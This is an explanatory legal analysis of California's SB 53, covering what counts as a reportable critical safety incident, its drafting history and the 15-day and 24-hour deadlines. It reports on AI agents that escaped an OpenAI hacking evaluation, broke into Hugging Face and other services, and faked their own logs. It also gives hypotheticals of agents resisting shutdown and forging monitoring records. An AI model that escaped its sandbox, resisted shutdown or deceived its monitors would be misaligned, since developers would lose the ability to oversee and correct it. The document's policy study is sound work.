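# California SB 53: what counts as a "critical safety incident" and how soon it must be reported

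## Who must report, and why California asked for reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is a state law about the companies that train the most compute-intensive AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires these companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the authorities. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines these as four kinds of event, three of which require actual harm. A developer has 15 days from discovering such an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state agency that receives and reviews the reports. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police.

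### Which companies have the duty

SB 53 defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the default threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. So a developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has a frontier model, at 1.1 × 10^26, although neither stage would have been enough alone.

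A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, which is why the theft of weights comes up so often in the history of this law.

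Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents. Revenue matters for other parts of the Act. Only large frontier developers, for instance, must publish a safety framework or send OES summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. A start-up with no revenue and one very big training run must report incidents to the state on the same terms as Google. But according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the final text dated 11 September, the civil penalty for failing to report, up to $1 million per violation, applies to large frontier developers, so the start-up would not face it.

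A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. But the duty to report concerns incidents involving its frontier models, and a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Under a literal reading, weights copied halfway through the run may not yet belong to a frontier model. Perhaps the drafters did not intend this. The Act encourages, but does not require, reports about foundation models below the threshold.

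The definitions do not depend on where a company has its headquarters. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the Assembly committee that doing business in California triggers the law, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

At the end of September 2025, Jason Winshell reported in the San Francisco Public Press that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI met both the compute test and the revenue test, which made them large frontier developers. His list leaves out any smaller company that met only the compute test, though such a company would also have to report incidents. The list is also more than a year old. It would now include any company that has since started a training run of the required size and whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million a year.

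The thresholds may change. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, includes a section requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The Legislature would have to enact any recommended update. The requirement does not cover the definitions of "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk".

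### What "catastrophic risk" means

Two of the four kinds of incident depend on a further term, so its definition does a good deal of work. A risk is catastrophic, in the Act's sense, if it is foreseeable and material and concerns one of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damaged or lost to a value above $1 billion. What the frontier developer does with a frontier model, whether it is developing, storing, using or deploying it, must also stand to make a material contribution to that outcome. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing at least one of the following:

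- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the conduct is a cyberattack or would, if a human had committed it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense);
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from three sources: information that the model outputs, if it is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from somewhere other than a foundation model; lawful activity of the federal government; and harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Property includes intangible property, but under a separate provision, a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage to property. A model that reduces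 a company's market value by $2 billion has therefore not met the threshold on that ground alone.

Because the harm must come from a single incident, the law may not cover large losses that build up across many incidents. If a model acting on its own stole $2 million from each of a thousand firms in unconnected thefts, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. The July 2025 draft was more likely to cover this case because it included any "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups objected that this wording was contradictory and vastly expanded the bill's scope, and the enacted text keeps only "single incident". The cyberattack clause also became narrower. The July draft covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" an attack, but the enacted text requires the model to act without meaningful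 human oversight. This seems to exclude a human hacker who uses a model as a tool and supervises it throughout.

### The case for incident reports

The Act grew out of the failure of SB 1047, an earlier and much stricter bill by Wiener that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how they were used, and said that regulation should rest on empirical evidence. He then commissioned the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published its final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June 2025.

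The working group argued for what it called adverse-event reporting because developers know far more about their models than governments do, and nobody can foresee every way a model will go wrong once people use it. In other fields, governments deal with this by collecting reports after a product is in use. The 16 July staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quotes the working group's examples: medical complications, equipment malfunctions, near misses and other unforeseen hazards. Pooled reports narrow the gap between what industry and the state know, help them coordinate on fixes, and give legislators data for judging whether further regulation would be worth its cost. The working group favored a hybrid system, with mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for downstream users. SB 53 follows this model fairly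 closely, since members of the public can also send reports to OES, though OES need not review them.

The Legislature put more weight on speed in its own findings. It declared that timely reporting is essential so that public authorities learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and can respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. It also found that not every developer's voluntary reporting was consistent or sufficient, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardized.

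Both arguments are largely arguments for early warning. Nobody is hurt in a near miss, and an emerging risk has not yet caused harm. Because of how the rule was drafted, however, most reportable incidents require an injury, a death or a catastrophe that has already happened, which is hard to reconcile with early warning.

### How the incident rule changed

SB 1047 had applied the early-warning idea by requiring developers to report certain increases in risk, even if no harm had occurred. The version that reached the governor, reproduced in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", meaning roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The increase in risk had to come from one of four causes: a model acting autonomously other than at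 a user's request; the theft, release, unauthorized access to or escape of its weights; a critical failure of the controls on it; or unauthorized use of it to cause or enable critical harm. The developer had to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of the incident or of facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred.

SB 53 took up incident reporting again in July 2025, with different wording and a longer deadline. The table sets out the main versions.

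| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53, 8 July 2025 | SB 53, committee amendments of 16 July | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, or of large fine-tuned versions | Developers above 10^26 operations | The same, if revenue exceeds $100 million | Every frontier developer |
| Recipient | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General; an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | OES; an appropriate authority if danger is imminent |
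| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Deaths or serious injuries in the harm threshold | "Mass casualties" | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Theft of or access to weights | If it raises the risk of critical harm | Always | Always | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | No separate category | Death, injury, or damage to money or property | Death, injury or property damage | Death or bodily injury |
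| Model deceives its developer to subvert controls | No separate category | Always, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | The same | Only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Model first reaches a danger threshold set by its developer | No | No | Yes | No |

The 24-hour rule and the lower casualty figure were both in the committee's mark-up of 16 July, so neither was new in September. The 24-hour rule came from a concern about sending urgent reports to the Attorney General. New York's legislature had just passed a bill, the RAISE Act, with a 72-hour deadline, and the committee's staff asked whether 15 days was quick enough and whether the Attorney General was the right person to respond to an imminent threat, such as a developer discovering that its model had helped somebody make a bioweapon. Police and public safety agencies could act faster, so the amendments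 sent urgent cases to them.

The casualty figure has less reasoning behind it. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked Wiener in a hearing where the number 100 came from. "We had to pick a number," Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, later told the San Francisco Public Press. Winshell's article gives 5 September as the date the figure changed from 100 to 50, but the July mark-up already shows both figures and is the better evidence.

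The injury condition on weights was added late. It is absent from the July mark-up but present in the text that the committee analyzed on 11 September. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a log of the bill's progress, lists amendments between the two on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. The July amendments followed directly from the committee's vote, which leaves the two September dates. Winshell gives 5 September, which is probable but not certain, given the slip over the casualty figure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection treats the move from the Attorney General to OES as part of the same late round of changes. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the amendments the next day.

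The condition that some incidents must result in harm to count was plainly a response to general industry pressure, but no one has publicly acknowledged writing it. The committee's September analysis lists the restriction of some incident categories to "those that actually result in harm" among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". In July the Chamber of Commerce coalition had asked for an end to "vague triggers" and for more flexible deadlines, and had complained that developers would have to report incidents in systems they did not control. At the September hearing Wiener said that the floor amendments followed intensive work with stakeholders, including the Newsom administration. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, also described negotiations with the governor's office. Mebust said that tech companies, safety experts and academics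 were involved too, that Anthropic had given technical assistance, and that Wiener had held discussions with the trade group TechNet. When the Public Press asked who had been involved in particular line edits, Wiener's staff replied that they were unable to answer.

Even after the late changes, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless it was amended further, partly because a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days. Anthropic supported the bill.

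Criticism from the other side focused on stolen model weights. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another of the bill's co-sponsors, told Winshell that a thief with full control of a stolen model can train its safeguards away. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, called the exfiltration of weights "a huge, huge red flag" for the authorities because it makes the later injuries possible. In her view, the enacted rule has the sequence backwards because the state learns of the theft only after someone has used the stolen model to hurt people. That objection seems right about mandatory reports, and it is strongest for thefts where a quick warning could have prevented harm.

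## Deciding whether an event is a critical safety incident

An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any one of four descriptions in section 22757.11(d) of the Business and Professions Code. In statutory order, and mostly in the words of the enacted text that AGORA reproduces, they are:

1. "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" the weights of a frontier model, if it "results in death or bodily injury";
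2. harm that results from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk";
3. a "loss of control of a frontier model" that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" so as to "subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer, provided that this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

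Exfiltrating weights means copying them out of the developer's systems. The first and third descriptions require an injury or a death, and the second requires a catastrophe. If nobody has been hurt and the damage is well short of $1 billion, the event is reportable only under the fourth description, which requires that the model deceived its developer and that some further conditions hold.

The same section defines twelve terms, including "model weight" and "property", but not most of the terms that hard cases depend on, such as "bodily injury", "loss of control", "deceptive techniques" and "evaluation". The web page where OES takes reports, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, does not define them either and refers readers to the text of the bill. Developers therefore have to interpret these terms themselves.

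### Stolen weights, catastrophes and loss of control

The wording on weights covers unauthorized access and tampering as well as exfiltration, regardless of who is responsible. It would include an employee who exceeds their permissions and, presumably, a model that copies its own weights to an outside server. The injury condition probably applies to all three categories, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that late amendments limited certain categories of incident to cases of actual harm. Read very literally, the condition could apply only to exfiltration, which would make every unauthorized login to a weights server reportable.

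"Bodily injury" probably includes injuries that are not serious, because the definition of catastrophic risk uses "serious injury" and the 24-hour rule uses "serious physical injury". A broken wrist should be enough, and only one person needs to be hurt. Causation is harder to judge. Suppose a thief strips the safeguards from stolen weights and sells the copy to a gang, the gang uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies in an ambulance on the way to a more distant hospital. The theft made the death possible, but two further crimes came in between. The Act does not settle whether the theft "results in" the death, and the developer may never learn of the connection.

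The second description depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, with its thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, assumes that the actual harm must reach that scale. This is the natural reading, since a risk materializes when the harm in question occurs, but it has the awkward result of excluding some deadly attacks. Suppose a model gives an attacker expert help with a nerve agent, the attacker releases it in a railway station, and a quick evacuation limits the toll to six deaths. Nobody took the model's weights, the model did what its user asked, and it deceived no one. On the strict reading, none of the four descriptions fits, and the developer has no duty to report. A looser reading, on which a catastrophic risk can partly materialize, would cover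 the attack but has little support in the text.

The Act does not define "loss of control" of a model. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, which suggests escape or resistance. "Loss of control" could also cover a developer that simply cannot stop what it has started. John Lindsay, who leads strategic security engagement at OpenAI, told a joint Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026 that the phrase has both technical and legal meanings. According to CalMatters' transcript, he said that the company considers several factors, including whether the model was directed towards the objective it was given and whether humans could contain its actions. The first factor could narrow the term considerably, because a developer might argue that it never lost control of an agent that used forbidden means to pursue its assigned goal.

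Under the third description, a loss of control that injures one person is a critical safety incident, whether or not the injury was foreseeable. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, misdescribed this requirement. She said that a loss of control would have to be reasonably foreseeable to lead to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, which is the threshold for catastrophic risk.

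### Deception of the developer

The fourth description has four conditions, and an event must meet all of them.

The model must first use deceptive techniques. A false status report or a forged log entry would clearly count, and an honest mistake would not, but much behavior between these is hard to classify. Arnold and Llerena call deception notoriously hard to define, especially if it depends on an AI agent's intentions. The word "techniques" may help a little, because it puts the focus on what the model did. If a model writes a false log entry that hides a forbidden action, a developer could reasonably call that a deceptive technique without first settling whether the model has intentions.

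The model must also deceive the frontier developer, and the deception must serve to subvert that developer's controls or monitoring. Lying to a customer does not qualify. For example, if a bank runs a frontier model and the model falsifies the records the bank uses to supervise it, the fourth description does not apply unless the model also deceived the company that built it.

The exception for evaluations applies only to the fourth description, and only when the developer designed the evaluation to bring out the deception. For example, developers sometimes give a model an opportunity to switch off its monitoring and lie about having done so, to see whether it will. The exception covers a lie told in that test, but not unexpected deception during a test of the model's chemistry or programming skills. If a model escapes control during any evaluation and injures somebody, the developer must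 report it under the third description.

Finally, the manner of the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The word "demonstrate" suggests that the deception need not itself make a catastrophe more likely, and that revealing a higher risk than the developer had reason to assume is enough. But the Act sets no baseline, so the increase might be measured against the developer's last assessment, its previous model, or other companies' models. It is also unclear which deceptions meet this condition. Evading the developer's control is one of the kinds of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic, and a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring is already some way towards evading control. If every such deception were enough, however, the condition would be redundant. A court would presumably look for something more, such as a sign that the model could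 cause harm on a catastrophic scale.

### Three short cases

If thieves break into a developer's servers, copy the weights of its best model and offer them for sale, but nobody is hurt, the theft is not a critical safety incident. The first description doesn't apply because nobody was injured, and the fourth doesn't apply because any deception was by the thieves rather than the model. This is true even if the weights are worth $2 billion. Weights are probably intangible property, which the Act counts, but a loss of property is catastrophic only if it arises from an incident in which the model itself does one of the listed things, and here the model did nothing. The theft would become a critical safety incident once someone died or was injured as a result of it.

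In the second case, a developer tries to shut down an agent that runs on its frontier model. The agent keeps working from another server and sends a command to a warehouse robot, which breaks a worker's arm. The developer must report this because its loss of control of the model caused a bodily injury. If the robot had destroyed $900 million worth of stock and hurt nobody, the developer would not have to report it, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth description requires.

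The third case involves no escape or injury. A developer uses its own model to write software inside the company, and an engineer finds that the model has been skipping security checks and forging the entries that the monitoring system reads. The model deceived its developer, and did so during ordinary work rather than an evaluation. The incident can count even though the public cannot yet use the model, since the Act requires OES's reporting form to include whether an incident was associated with internal use. It is unclear whether the developer must report it, because that depends on whether the forgery shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It probably does not if the model was only taking shortcuts on a billing program. The case for reporting is much stronger if the model was hiding that it had given itself access to the systems that store its weights.

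### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data sets. OpenAI had been running an internal evaluation of the models' hacking ability, and the agents were looking for the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It did not yet know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

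The agents carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico figure cited in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for the August hearing. Mission Local reported in September that about 700 agents joined the attack. They obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI disclosed on 28 July that they had also used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. Lindsay said at the hearing that OpenAI had found no evidence of any access to its own customers' data, or of broad access to Hugging Face customers' data. Nobody was physically injured. OpenAI stopped the evaluations involved and deactivated the unreleased model.

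Nobody was injured, so the event does not fit the first or third description, and the damage was far below the level that the second requires. Whether OpenAI lost control of its agents therefore makes no difference under SB 53, although much of the public argument has been about that question. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, quoted Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, who called the hack a wake-up call "to take loss of control seriously". Lindsay declined to give the hearing a legal classification while OpenAI was still investigating, but he could have accepted the label without creating a duty to report.

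Arnold and Llerena examined the conditions for the remaining category, deception, in July, within days of OpenAI's announcement, and found some uncertainty in each. They note that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, so the question arises under the laws of three states.

They thought the agents' conduct might qualify as deceptive techniques, since the agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its evaluation with stolen information. But they also thought the agents might have just used every available means to solve the task and hidden nothing. Public reports at the time did not show whether the agents had tried to conceal what they were doing. Later evidence has mostly settled this point. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's permission and published its findings in late August. The agents had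 disguised their actions, according to Defense One (2026), and had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. If OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor its agents, then faking them was also deception against the developer that subverted its monitoring. Deception aimed only at Hugging Face would not count.

The Act excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and two press accounts describe this exception too broadly. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the Act "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Mission Local described all reportable incidents, including injuries and deaths, as ones that happen outside an evaluation. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability, so Arnold and Llerena consider the condition that the deception occur outside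 an evaluation designed to elicit it arguably met. They add that the evaluation's design did not, to their knowledge, include an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that it was testing whether the models would get around controls, since it had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse and prompted them to find complex attack paths. This argument seems weaker, because asking a model to break into a practice target is not the same as asking it to falsify the company's own records.

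Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet. Autonomous hacking ability increases the possible consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI models. The intrusion injured no one and caused limited financial loss, so they see it as far from the mass casualties or enormous damage that the Act addresses. Hugging Face's own analysis, as described in the committee's background paper, gives their view some support. It found that most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, though the models worked much faster than any human.

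The argument that this condition is met is stronger than their analysis suggests. The condition concerns risk, so the small losses in this case do not settle the question. The Act's list of dangerous conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control, and the agents did the first and very probably the second. OpenAI itself wrote that the incident implied that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". Defense One quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who co-led the investigation, describing the incident as "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of agents behaving in unintended ways. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the models were fixated on a narrow testing goal, and stealing test answers is far less serious than causing a billion dollars in damage. On the evidence now public, the first three conditions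 look met, and the fourth is arguable either way.

OES reached a firmer conclusion. At the 10 August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, its deputy director for homeland security, whether any reports had come in through the SB 53 portal. He answered that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He did not go through the conditions. Bauer-Kahan then listed the requirements as she understood them, which were the thresholds for computing power and spending, and either injury or death to 50 people or a billion dollars in damage. Neither mentioned deception. Nor does the committee's background paper, which describes a duty to report incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. OES may therefore have considered only the harm. If it did consider deception, it must have found at least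 one condition unmet, most likely the last. Either way, Snow spoke before METR published its evidence about the faked logs.

OES did not change its position afterwards. A spokesperson told Mission Local, for an article published on 9 September, that the Act was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is true, as three intrusions by Anthropic's models illustrate. Kyla Guru, who manages cyber threats policy at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company found them when it checked its evaluation logs after OpenAI's disclosure. Someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, and the models broke into real organizations whose names resembled those of the practice targets. Nothing in her account suggests that the models hid anything from Anthropic, so the intrusions do not meet the first condition of the fourth description.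 Guru added that one of the models was not a frontier model. If she was using the Act's definition, Anthropic would not have had to report that model's conduct even if it had injured someone.

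## Reporting within 15 days or 24 hours

Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces in full, sets two deadlines. A frontier developer must report any critical safety incident involving its frontier models to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that an incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", it must disclose it within 24 hours to an authority appropriate to the nature of the incident, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction.

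The 24-hour disclosure therefore need not go to OES. If a gang is using a model to attack hospitals, for example, the police are the obvious choice. The developer must also make the disclosure "as required by law", which is unclear but probably means only that the developer must follow any other reporting law that applies.

The 24-hour rule applies only when the imminent risk comes from a critical safety incident, so the event must already fit one of the four descriptions, three of which require that harm has already happened. If a developer learned that thieves had copied its weights and planned to attack a hospital tonight, SB 53 would not oblige it to call the police, because nobody has been hurt yet and so there is no critical safety incident. The case that prompted the rule was a developer discovering that its model had helped somebody make a bioweapon. Even in that case, unless the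 model had also deceived its developer, the duty would begin only after somebody used the weapon, and on the strict reading of "materialization" only after a catastrophe.

### Whether urgent cases need two reports

Some summaries treat the two deadlines as alternatives. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the 15 days as "shortened to 24 hours" in cases of imminent danger. A law-firm summary, Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures*, says developers must report to OES within 15 days "or" to another authority within 24 hours. The statute gives this reading some support because it makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour rule.

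The better reading is that an urgent incident requires both the 24-hour disclosure and the 15-day report. The 15-day duty covers "any" critical safety incident. "Subject to" normally gives one rule priority where two conflict, but a developer can tell the police within 24 hours and still report to OES within 15 days. If the urgent disclosure replaced the ordinary report, OES might never learn of the most dangerous incidents, because nothing in the section requires the police to pass them on. That would fit poorly with the instruction, in AGORA's copy of the Act, to construe the law liberally to achieve its purposes. In any case, a developer can avoid the problem by doing both, which adds only one short form.

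The previous section's example, in which an escaped agent's command to a warehouse robot broke a worker's arm, shows how the ordinary deadline works. The dates are invented.

| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The agent resists a shutdown and carries on from another server | No critical safety incident yet |
| 2 March | The robot breaks the worker's arm | The event now meets the definition, but the developer does not know about the injury |
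| 4 March | The developer stops the agent | No imminent risk remains |
| 9 March | The warehouse owner reports the injury, and the developer traces it to the agent | Discovery: the 15 days begin |
| 24 March | | Last day to report to OES |

For the 24-hour deadline, take stolen weights and a death that a court would accept as a result of the theft.

| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2027, 9 a.m. | Police show the developer that a gang used its stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, and that a patient died | Discovery: the 15 days begin |
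| 12 May, 2 p.m. | The developer learns that the gang is about to attack a second hospital | The 24 hours begin |
| 13 May, 2 p.m. | | Latest time to tell the police or another appropriate authority |
| 25 May | | Last day to report to OES, if both duties apply |

The Act does not state when the 24 hours begin. The natural starting point is when the developer discovers the imminent risk, which may be days after it discovers the incident. If the gang planned its second attack for the evening of 12 May, the developer could meet the deadline and still warn the police too late.

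### When a developer "discovers" an incident

The Act does not define "discovering". It could mean noticing the first sign of trouble, learning the facts that make the event reportable, or concluding that those facts meet the legal definition. SB 1047 started its 72-hour deadline when the developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, but SB 53 has no such wording. Knowledge of the facts still seems the most sensible test, because otherwise a developer could delay discovery by not asking its lawyers whether the event meets the definition. That test leaves open whose knowledge counts and whether an unread alert is enough.

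The choice of discovery date can move the deadline by weeks. Suppose OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face had been reportable. Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May 2026. OpenAI did not announce its role until 21 July. If it discovered the incident on 31 May, the report would have been due on 15 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. If it discovered the incident on 21 July, the report would have been due on 5 August.

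California and OpenAI dispute what the company understood in May. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI, alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI maintains that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, could not settle the matter. OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

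Odd activity alone is also not a critical safety incident. The only description the intrusion might fit is the one about deceiving the developer, so the 15 days arguably would not have begun until OpenAI knew about the deception. The investigators published their evidence of faked logs in late August. If OpenAI first learned of the faking then, its deadline would have fallen in September, two months after the attack.

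A deadline that runs from discovery also gives more time to a developer that monitors its models badly. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) says that agents had worked to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a milder case, in which one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained of a delay of roughly two months. The tip injured nobody, so SB 53 did not apply. But if it had been reportable, a notice sent to OES in early October would probably have been on time.

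The Act partly addresses this. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and it can face a penalty for not following that framework. A large developer that promises continuous monitoring and doesn't do it may therefore break the law before it discovers an incident.

### What to report, and where

OES takes reports through what it calls the TFAIA Portal, after the initials of the Act. The link is on the web page of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and Cal OES describes submissions as confidential. Developers and members of the public use the same portal. The reporting mechanism must include four items:

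- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The list is short and does not include the cause, the name of the model, or what the developer has done to prevent a recurrence. The second item is the most demanding because the developer has to explain which of the four descriptions the event fits. This may be even harder for a member of the public, who might know that a chatbot was involved in a death but not how much computing power was used to train it.

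A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report, but the section does not require it to, even if it reported one injury and later finds that there were twelve. The Act separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An honest first report would usually fall within that exception.

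OES must review every report from a frontier developer, but the section does not require it to investigate, reply or order any remedy. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says that early choices, including how to triage incident information, will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

OES or the Attorney General may send a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The list does not include companies that a model has attacked or other AI companies, even those whose models have the same fault.

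The public cannot obtain the reports under the California Public Records Act because, according to the Legislature, their contents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The public may eventually see an annual report from OES, due from 1 January 2027, with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. OES must send this report to the Legislature and the governor, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, shows no annual report filed so far.

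Anonymity will be hard to achieve when only a handful of companies must report. If the first annual report describes one incident, readers could probably match it to a news story, unless OES removes so much detail that they learn almost nothing. The Attorney General must publish a similar summary of whistleblower reports on the same schedule.

### Complying through a federal standard

A developer can meet the Act's reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that OES has designated for this purpose. The federal standard must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its requirements for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. It does not have to require reports to California.

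To use this route, a developer declares its intent to OES. It then complies with California's reporting rule to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates SB 53. This arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or OES revokes the designation, which OES must do if the standard no longer qualifies. A voluntary federal guideline would thus bind any developer that chose it, and California would enforce it. The drawback for the state is that reports might go only to the federal government.

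OES's reporting page does not mention any designated standard, but a candidate now exists. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the cyber-defense agency CISA and the National Security Agency issued voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Hoefer explains that the practices cover significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected, and provide channels for sharing near misses with the three agencies. They are stricter than SB 53 on events like the Hugging Face intrusion. But because they concern training and evaluation, they would be a poor substitute for SB 53 when a model already on the market loses control and injures a customer. OES would have to decide whether a standard that is stricter in one area and weaker in another is "substantially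 equivalent".

### Penalties, and doubts about compliance

Only large frontier developers face a civil penalty for failing to report. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act does not specify whether a report 30 days late counts as one violation or thirty.

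The Attorney General might try to use other laws against a smaller developer that hides an incident, because the Act does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

The larger difficulty is finding out that a company has failed to report. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), published before the law took effect, that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Act does protect employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents who report to the Attorney General what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation by their company.

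At the Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", but she did not accuse any company of hiding a particular incident. Because the definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow, a complete absence of reports would not show whether companies were complying.

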